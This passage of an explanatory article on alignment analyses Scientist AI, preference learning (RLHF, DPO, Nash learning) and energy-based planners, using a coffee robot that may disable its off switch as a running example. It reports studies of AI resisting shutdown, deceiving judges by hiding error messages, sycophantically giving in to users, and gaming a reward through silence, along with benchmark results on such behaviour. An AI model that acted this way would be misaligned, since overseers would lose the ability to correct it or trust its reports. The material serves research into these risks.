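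The system would treat "someone wrote X" as a different statement from "X is true". Suppose a driver's log says that the off switch was dead. If one switch in ten is dead, and drivers report a dead switch 90% of the time when it is dead and 30% of the time when it works, the probability that it really was dead is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.3} = 25\%.$$

An ordinary language model learns to predict what a person would write, while the Scientist AI would learn to estimate whether what they wrote is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, argues that this training removes the incentive to copy the deception and self-preservation found in human writing.

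Bengio and colleagues recognize that the system could still influence the world through its users, for example by making self-fulfilling predictions. They would therefore train it on fixed data, give it no memory that persists between questions, and let users ask what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the safety argument. Their central requirement is that training never select a predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions, which also forbids choosing between versions by how well they did after release. They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even behind the guardrail:

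$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest fraction of possible predictors that are dangerous at any given level of loss, before training favors some over others. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan required the guardrail to miss 20 separate dangers, and it missed each one independently with probability 0.1, the chance of missing all 20 would be $10^{-20}$. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards such a pattern.

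This argument is hardest to defend for learned optimizers, because a single hidden goal could produce all 20 errors, which then wouldn't be independent. Training might also favor such a system without rewarding any consequences, if search is a compact way to predict people. That would make $C$ large. Bengio and colleagues reply that the optimizer would have to produce errors that raise the loss, or reveal itself in the explanations the system must give. But they assume a limit on $C$ instead of deriving one, and they acknowledge that hidden optimizers remain a concern. The theorem clarifies what someone would have to show, but it doesn't settle whether training produces learned optimizers.

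The 2026 paper specifies what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished method for it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the approach falls short in both practice and theory, and that a successful version would have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. Another objection is that predictions made as if nobody will read them are less accurate when people do read them. The newer design instead has the system predict the effects of releasing each answer, without training on those effects.

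People may want a Scientist AI to provide plans as well as probabilities. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the design is more compatible with agency than his earlier presentations suggested. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had already warned that asking for plans likely to succeed could mimic reward maximization. A coffee-fetching robot that always took the action an honest predictor rated most likely to succeed would still disable its off switch, unless the guardrail classified that as a harm.

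## Pairwise preference learning

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Pairwise preference learning trains a system on these judgments. Nobody has to supply a reward, but the most common methods infer one from the judgments.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into the chance of winning a comparison. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

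$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. The win rate depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the formula in two steps:

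1. Judges compare pairs of responses, and developers train a network called a reward model to give scores that make these judgments likely. Its loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.
2. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the scores.

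The second step usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

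The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the system favors responses that the reference policy rarely gives. A smaller $\beta$ lets the system move further from the reference policy.

RLHF therefore trains on a scalar reward. The comparisons only save someone from having to write the reward by hand.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began with a known formula for the policy that maximizes the objective above:

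$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between their scores, so it cancels. Putting this reward into the reward model's loss produces a loss for the language model itself. If $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of response $y$, the loss is

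$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big).$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training step makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log \rho(y)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward compatible with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in this form. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, DPO would therefore reach the same policy as the two-step method.

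DPO still has a scalar, the implicit reward, but it plays a different role from the reward in reinforcement learning. When the pairs are fixed, DPO's training doesn't score what the system itself does. The implicit reward reflects the results of actions only to the extent that the judges considered those results.

### What the judges of the coffee robot can see

Suppose judges compare pairs of coffee runs. In one run of each pair, the robot disabled its off switch, and in the other it walked past. The judges see only whether the coffee arrived, and they split ties evenly. The disabling run always delivers. Half the time the other run delivers too, and the judges choose the disabling run in half of these ties. Otherwise the other run ends in a shutdown, and they always choose the disabling run. Overall, they prefer it in

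$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 75\%$$

of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10.

If the reference policy is a clone of the human drivers, it disables the switch 20% of the time. At DPO's optimum, the probability $p$ of disabling it satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times e^{(\ln 3)/\beta} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 3^{1/\beta}.$$

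| What the judges see | Pairs in which they prefer the disabling run | Robot disables the switch, $\beta = 1$ | Robot disables the switch, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the results | 75% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| Only the results, with a dead switch | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| The disabling as well, which they dislike | 25% | 8% | under 0.001% |

The trained policy contains the reward. At $\beta = 1$, the implicit reward is $\ln(0.43/0.2) \approx 0.76$ for disabling the switch and $\ln(0.57/0.8) \approx -0.34$ for walking past it, so the gap is again 1.10.

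With a dead switch, every comparison is a tie, so the robot keeps the drivers' habit. Of the 43% in the first row, 20 percentage points are copied from the drivers, and the other 23 appear only when the switch could stop the coffee from arriving. Those 23 points are an instrumental drive, even though nobody wrote a reward and the robot need not have made any runs of its own during training. If the judges never compared runs with a dead switch, the robot might show the higher rate with dead switches too.

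The first and last rows could describe the same judges, who would object to the disabling if they knew about it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF with judges who see only part of what happens. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the judges take a lack of error messages as a good sign, the assistant learns in training to hide them.

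"When Your AIs Deceive You" studies training on preferences from judges who see only part of what the system does. It proves that if this training leads to a worse policy than full information would, the policy either makes the judges overestimate its results more than the best policy would, sacrifices some real value to make a good impression, or both. This can happen even if the system has no beliefs about its judges. Accounting for what the judges couldn't see sometimes solves the problem, but in other cases their judgments fit several different rewards.

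### Preferences that form a circle

Some sets of preferences fit no scalar reward. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question briefly, in detail or with a joke, and its users form three equal groups. The first prefers the detailed answer to the brief one, the second prefers the brief answer to the joke, and the third prefers the joke to the detailed answer. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs and splits evenly when asked to choose. If we pool their judgments, detailed beats brief, brief beats the joke, and the joke beats detailed, each in two-thirds of comparisons.

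Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response wins two-thirds of the time when it scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than the other response. The detailed answer would therefore need to lead the brief one by 0.69, the joke would need to lead the detailed answer by the same amount, and the brief answer would need to lead the joke by the same amount. No scores can satisfy all three conditions, because the brief answer would have to score $3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08$ higher than itself.

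Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example with this structure to motivate another method. They train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates how often people prefer the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Here the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. Against this mixture, any single answer wins

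$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The Nash policy and a reward-maximizing policy respond differently to a small change in the mix of users. If the first group shrinks to 31.3% and the other two grow to 34.3% each, a reward model scores the brief answer slightly higher than the others. A policy that maximizes this score, with no penalty for diverging from the reference policy, always answers briefly. The Nash policy shifts only to 34.3% brief answers, 34.3% detailed answers and 31.3% jokes.

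Circles may be common when there are many possible responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that scores can reproduce a majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no circle. It also shows that, under one standard model of how people rank responses, a circle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, even with only three judges.

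Nash learning still trains on a numerical reward, but the reward for a given response can change depending on which opponent's response it is compared with. The system writes a response, a preference model estimates the chance that it beats the opponent's, and a policy gradient treats that chance as the reward.

The method doesn't protect the off switch either. In 75% of comparisons, judges who see only results prefer the run in which the AI disables the switch. Preferences between two options can't form a cycle, so without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the equilibrium is to disable the switch every time.

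Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summarizing text, with another language model as the judge. One of their models beat an RLHF model in about 60% of comparisons. They don't conclude that Nash learning is better, because the two methods relied on different learned models of what people prefer.

### What models learn from pairs without human judges

Developers often make preference pairs without asking anyone to compare the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers took one response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B. They always labeled the large model's response as better.

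Training the model to imitate more of the large model's responses made it worse, but training it with DPO on the pairs made it better. The model therefore learned something from the contrast within the pairs that it did not learn from imitating the better responses.

The contrast can also teach unintended behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a related model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, by having a user insist that its correct answers to factual questions were wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

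The preference data contained no examples of a model giving in like this. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, and 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. Half of the main data paired responses from the same two Qwen models, and the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller. DPO on those pairs alone raised the rate to 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's responses counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

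The implicit reward helps explain this. If one model $C$ wrote all the preferred responses and another model $R$ wrote all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each model would write $y$. This reward favors whatever the first model does more often than the second, including habits that don't make a response better. Across 15 more training runs with other pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in was a good predictor of the trained model's rate. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

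Giving in to a user isn't an instrumental drive, but the same process could in principle pass one on, such as a tendency to resist shutdown. This could happen if the model that wrote the preferred responses had a stronger tendency to resist, even if no pair mentioned shutdown.

### Tests for instrumental drives

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires about their preferences. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports their finding that models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, and that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals. These were questionnaire answers from models trained with a scalar reward, so they provide little evidence about preference learning without one.

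In 2025, He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The benchmark has 76 written tasks covering six kinds of behavior: evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behavior, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one task, the model manages a project that has fallen behind because a team member is ill, and it must write a progress report for a boss who may replace it if he thinks the project will fail. For each task, the model writes one response, and another language model judges whether the response shows the behavior being tested.

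*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to test OLMo-3-7B-Think after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and at 14 points during and after reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
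| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 (the peak) | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose during the stage without an explicit reward and ended at its lowest after the stage with one. We would expect the opposite if scalar rewards were the main source of instrumental behavior.

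The evidence for the rise at the DPO stage is weak, however. Of the 76 tasks, 18 changed from not instrumental to instrumental between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and 8 changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The evidence for the fall from supervised fine-tuning to the final model is stronger. Thirteen tasks changed to not instrumental and 3 to instrumental, a split that would occur about 2% of the time under the same assumption. In a larger model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the final model, but the researchers didn't test it after DPO.

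The labels are uncertain. A second judge model's labels matched the first's on 69% of responses on average, 64% after DPO, and only 55% at the peak, which is little better than chance. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. A model that reasons at length may not have reached its answer within that limit, which could affect the results for some training stages more than others.

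Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. This is plausible, but the reinforcement learning wasn't limited to such tasks. According to *Olmo 3*, about a fifth of the prompts were general chat, for which another language model scored the responses. That scoring could also have discouraged responses that the benchmark counts as instrumental. One possible cause of the rise after DPO is a difference between the two Qwen models that supplied the pairs. Running the benchmark on both would be a simple first test.

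The study has no base model for comparison, but Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran InstrumentalEval on Qwen3 base models and on versions with further training. Each task ended with a short instruction either to keep working without interruption and hold on to resources, or to be transparent and accept being overridden.

| Model | Instrumental responses when encouraged | Instrumental responses when discouraged |
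|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, instruction-tuned | 81.7% | 2.8% |

The base models gave many instrumental responses before any training on preferences or rewards. Further training mainly made the models more responsive to the instruction, whether it encouraged or discouraged such responses. Without a neutral version of the prompts, we can't tell whether the training made instrumental responses more or less common overall. The two studies also used different judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

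Neither study varies whether the instrumental behavior would help with the task, as the coffee example does with a switch that doesn't work. Some prompts also invite the behavior, including one that asks the model to describe any steps it might take "that humans may not immediately notice". A model could therefore have copied the behavior instead of deriving it from a goal.

### Why staying close to a predictor may not be enough

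The KL penalty in RLHF is partly a safety measure. If a policy has a finite KL divergence from a trusted person's behavior, it can never do anything the person would certainly not do. But Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that the reference policy is only a prediction of what people do. A careful predictor gives some probability to actions that no person would take, because its training data is too limited to rule them out.

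The penalty for always taking an action is the logarithm of one over its probability under the reference policy. For the coffee robot, the penalty for disabling the switch every time is $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.6$. For an action that the reference policy takes once in 22,000 times, the penalty is about 10. If the person would never take that action, a penalty measured against the person instead of the reference policy would be infinite.

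Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter models more weight. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any model of the person. It has a twin that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens, and from then on predicts whatever actions earn the most reward.
2. Describing the twin takes $\Delta$ more bits, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original model's weight.
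3. Until the event happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights.
4. When the event happens, a system can switch to maximizing reward. Its total penalty from then on is at most $\Delta \ln 2$, however long it continues.

For example, if the twin takes 20 more bits, the predictor gives it a weight of about one in a million. An imitator would almost never act on it, but a system trained to maximize reward could do so every time for a total penalty of about 14. Simple events that have never happened before also keep occurring, even after a lot of data.

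This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe. Human data are evidence against a model that always treats people as reward maximizers, but not against one that departs from human behavior only in new situations. The second kind of model has little effect on an imitator, but reinforcement learning can find and exploit it.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using the Mixtral-8x7B base model as the reference policy. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its KL budget on the first few silences, after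 which the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added little KL divergence.

With a budget of 10, the agent was silent less consistently. But a policy within that budget can't be much more unusual than something the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore a student in even that share of real conversations. Another language model judged the original model's conversations better than the budget-10 agent's 85% of the time. Lengthening the conversations without raising the total budget didn't make the silences less frequent.

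The experiment confirms that a small departure from a predictor can produce behavior that people would hardly ever show. It doesn't confirm the more worrying part of the theorem, that the system would switch to a general strategy of maximizing reward. Silence was simply an easy pattern for the base model to continue. The theorem also depends on a predictor that no one could build, though Cohen and colleagues think better predictors may resemble it in this respect.

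They describe all leading language models as trained with a KL penalty, which is no longer accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers have recently left it out. OLMo-3's developers left it out of the reinforcement learning stage and report that this didn't make training unstable or lead to over-optimization. A KL penalty therefore can't explain why OLMo-3's instrumental responses became less common.

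Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure. As long as that design's guarantee holds, a policy that stays close to the imitator must be at least as close to the demonstrator. No one yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models.

Critics object to keeping an AI close to human behavior because people may want it to reach ordinary ends by unusual means. For example, someone could recognize a cure for malaria as good even if the AI reached it through steps no researcher would have thought of. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach would limit what a superhuman system could achieve.

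## Energy-based models

Preference learning uses scores to train a policy, which then answers without them. A system built on an energy-based model still uses its score, called the energy, after training. Each time it answers, it searches for an output with low energy. Whether this search amounts to pursuing a goal depends on what the energy measures.

### Energy functions and training

LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, describe a model as a function $E(x,y)$ that measures how badly an answer $y$ fits an input $x$. The input might be a photograph, and the answer a label such as "car" or "truck". The system gives the answer with the lowest energy:

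$$y^* = \arg\min_{y} E(x,y)$$

If there are only a few possible labels, a program can compute the energy of each one and compare them. If the answer could be any English sentence, the program needs a shortcut, such as starting from a guess and repeatedly changing it to lower the energy. This search can get stuck at an answer that isn't the best one.

Energies have arbitrary units. The Boltzmann distribution turns them into probabilities:

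$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$, an answer whose energy is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. As $T$ approaches 0, the system almost always gives the lowest-energy answer.

The loss and the energy are different numbers. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, while answering a question changes the answer to lower the energy. One common loss is $-\log P(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is now the recorded answer. At $T = 1$ its gradient is

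$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta E(x,y^*) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x,y)\big].$$

Maximum-likelihood training lowers the energy of the recorded answer and raises the energy of the answers that are currently likely under the model. If training only lowered energy, the model could give every answer the same low energy, a failure that LeCun (2022) calls collapse in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He prefers to prevent collapse by limiting how many answers can have low energy, because the number of wrong answers whose energy must otherwise be raised can grow exponentially with the size of the answer.

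### Two energies for the coffee robot

An energy-based model can complete a pattern, such as a damaged photograph, or choose an action, such as "steer left". Suppose a developer trains one on the 100 human coffee runs. Up to a constant, the energy of each action becomes minus the logarithm of how often the drivers took it:

$$E(\text{disable}) = -\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61, \qquad E(\text{walk past}) = -\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$$

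A robot that samples at temperature 1 disables its off switch in 20% of runs, as often as the drivers did. A robot that minimizes the energy never disables it, but only because it always makes the drivers' most common choice. If the drivers had disabled the switch in 60% of runs, the minimizing robot would always disable it.

Now let the energy be minus the logarithm of the probability that the coffee arrives:

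$$E(\text{disable}) = -\ln 1 = 0, \qquad E(\text{walk past}) = -\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.69$$

Sampling at temperature 1 disables the switch in two-thirds of runs, and minimizing disables it every time.

A developer can also add the two energies. With equal weights, sampling from the sum disables the switch in a third of runs, which matches the probability Bayes' rule gives that a human driver disabled the switch, given that the coffee arrived. Minimizing the sum disables a working switch only if the coffee energy has more than twice the weight of the human energy.

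| What the energy measures | Working switch, sampling | Working switch, minimizing | Dead switch, sampling | Dead switch, minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How rare the action is among drivers | 20% | Never | 20% | Never |
| How unlikely coffee is after the action | 67% | Always | 50% | No preference |
| Both, with equal weight | 33% | Never | 20% | Never |
| Both, with coffee counting three times | 67% | Always | 20% | Never |

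The last row shows a clear instrumental drive. The minimizing robot always disables a switch that could stop the coffee and always leaves alone a switch that doesn't work, although most drivers left both switches alone.

### The link to reward

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, connect energy to reward through maximum entropy reinforcement learning. This method maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied behavior:

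$$\max_\pi\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\,\big]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the choice of action is, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. When there are finitely many actions, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}},$$

where the action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total of rewards and later bonuses after action $a$. This is a Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1 whose energy is $-Q(s,a)/\alpha$. For a robot with a reward of 1 per coffee, disabling the switch has a value of 1 and walking past has a value of ½. The robot disables the switch in 62% of runs at $\alpha = 1$ and in 99.3% at $\alpha = 0.1$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the policy approaches ordinary reward maximization.

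The bonus can create a drive even without a reward. In the earlier example of the fork, going left switches a robot off and going right leads to a choice of three rooms. If every reward is zero and later bonuses count in full, the best policy makes all four endings equally likely. The robot then switches itself off 25% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose evenly at the fork. It favors the path with more options because the objective includes the variety of its future actions.

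The link also works in reverse, since any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for the reward $\alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. This direction is less informative because the reward, like Shah's utility function, merely restates the behavior.

Haarnoja and colleagues' own system does learn from a scalar reward, since its energy comes from rewards for its own actions.

### Searching for a good fit

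Implicit behavioral cloning uses an energy-based model for imitation. The model learns an energy for each pair of situation and action, and the robot takes the action with the lowest energy. This helps when demonstrators disagree. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, an ordinary network trained to minimize squared error may average their steering and drive straight at it, whereas an energy function can assign low energy to both routes.

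*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) found that this approach often did better than the usual forms of cloning, including on tasks with camera images and many-dimensional actions. Real robots learned tasks requiring 1 mm precision from human demonstrations. But training can be difficult. *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (Ta, Cousineau and colleagues, 2022) warns that methods designed for energy models without an input may generalize badly when applied to models with one.

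A robot like this is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense because it searches for low-energy actions. But its objective measures how closely an action matches what the demonstrators did, and the search doesn't predict the action's consequences. If the robot's usual route is blocked, the search can't find another unless the demonstrations suggest one.

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of search to text and images in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*. Their model starts with a random prediction, computes an energy that measures how well the prediction fits the context, and improves the prediction by gradient descent on that energy. It can take more steps on harder problems. The researchers used no rewards or separate checking model.

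As data, model size or computation increased, the energy-based model improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Extra computation when answering improved its language predictions 29% more than it improved the transformer's. It also removed noise from images better than a diffusion model while running the network 99% fewer times. The gains from extra computation were larger on data that differed more from the training data.

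These results show that a network can learn to use a search without any reward, but the search improves a prediction. When the candidates are single actions, minimizing the energy means always making the drivers' most common choice. For text, each candidate is a set of probabilities for the next token, so minimizing the energy doesn't have this effect.

### Planning by minimizing energy

Du, Lin and Mordatch (2019), in *Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, minimize energy over a whole plan. Their network learns an energy $E_\theta(s_t,s_{t+1})$ for each pair of successive states, which is low if the step looks plausible. A plan that starts at $s_1$ and should end near the goal $g$ has the total energy

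$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} E_\theta(s_t,s_{t+1}) + (s_T-g)^2.$$

The program tries many variations of a plan, gives more weight to those with low energy, and repeats. Another component finds the actions that would produce the planned states. The robot acts until what happens differs significantly from the plan. Training then lowers the energy of the steps that happened and raises the energy of the steps the program had planned.

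The learned part of this energy describes how the world changes, and the developer adds the goal as a separate term. *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (2019) similarly uses energy to check whether a plan is plausible and a reward to specify the goal.

Du and colleagues compared their energy-based planner with one that used an ordinary network to predict the result of each action. The scores are negative distances from the goal, so numbers closer to zero are better. When both planners learned while controlling a simulated robot arm, the energy-based planner scored −3,782 and the other −9,360. With training data collected in advance, the differences were smaller, and the ordinary network did better in a maze.

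They also tested a form of rerouting by placing a large obstacle that was absent from training between a moving particle and its goal. The energy-based planner planned a route around it and scored −61.94, compared with −81.24 for the other planner. The training loss measured only how plausible each step was, but the complete system behaved in a goal-directed way because the planner searched for steps that led to the goal.

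The planner still explored when it had no goal. A simulated arm moving at random needed over 200,000 steps to visit as many positions as the planner did, more than 100 times the number the planner needed. Du and colleagues explain that training leaves the energies of unvisited states arbitrary. These energies change during training, and when they happen to become low, the planner moves toward those states. No part of the energy measures novelty, though the behavior looks like curiosity.

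A planner that chooses states can treat luck as something it controls, just as a model conditioned on an outcome can. Suppose the energy of a complete coffee run is minus the logarithm of its frequency in the human recordings, and the plan must end with coffee. Runs that walked past the switch without anyone pressing it outnumber runs that disabled it by 40 to 20, so the lowest-energy plan is to walk past and have nobody press the switch. That plan fails half the time. If the recordings came from a robot that chose at random, 50 runs in 100 would disable the switch and only 25 would walk past it without anyone pressing it. The same planner would then disable the switch every time.

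In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) treat choosing actions as a form of pattern completion. Their diffusion model starts with noise and removes it step by step to produce a plan. Diffusion models are closely related to energy-based models, but they predict the noise to remove instead of an energy. A developer can set a goal by fixing the first and last states of the plan, and the model fills in the rest, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a photograph. A second model can also score plans and steer the noise removal toward those with high scores.

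In the first case, the model only completes a sequence, but a robot that carries out the sequence moves toward the chosen end. Research on generating plans this way continued with *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026), which concerns safety, and *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026).

### Robot planning with V-JEPA 2

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied energy-based planning to real robot arms. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of video to predict an internal summary of the hidden parts of each clip, rather than their exact pixels. They then trained a second network to predict how a robot's actions would change this summary. The second network learned from less than 62 hours of robot video, including failed attempts, without rewards or labels for what the robot was trying to do.

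To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The energy of a sequence of actions $a_{1:T}$ is the distance between the predicted summary of the future and the summary $z_g$ of the goal picture:

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \big\lVert \hat z(a_{1:T}) - z_g \big\rVert_1$$

The planner draws many action sequences at random, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The robot then carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

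Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model they had trained further to imitate recorded actions, using later frames of each recording as goals. The table gives average success rates from ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
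| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up and place an object. The survey *World Models* (2026) highlights that V-JEPA 2 can plan without task-specific training or reward.

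This is good evidence that a system trained only to predict can pursue a goal once a planner uses its predictions. But the planner planned only one step ahead in the comparison with Cosmos, and it needed pictures of two intermediate stages to pick up and place objects. Assran and colleagues explain that prediction errors build up over longer plans and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

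A coffee robot with such a short horizon would probably not make a detour to disable its off switch, because the detour would at first take it further from the goal picture. Longer planning would remove this accidental protection. A goal picture that showed the switch intact might still discourage the robot from disabling it, if the network's summary included the switch.

### LeCun's design and its critics

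V-JEPA 2 implements part of a larger design that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. LeCun, then chief AI scientist of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, is now executive chairman of AMI Labs. His proposed agent plans as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module adds up the costs of those states.
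5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total cost. The agent then carries out the first action and starts again.

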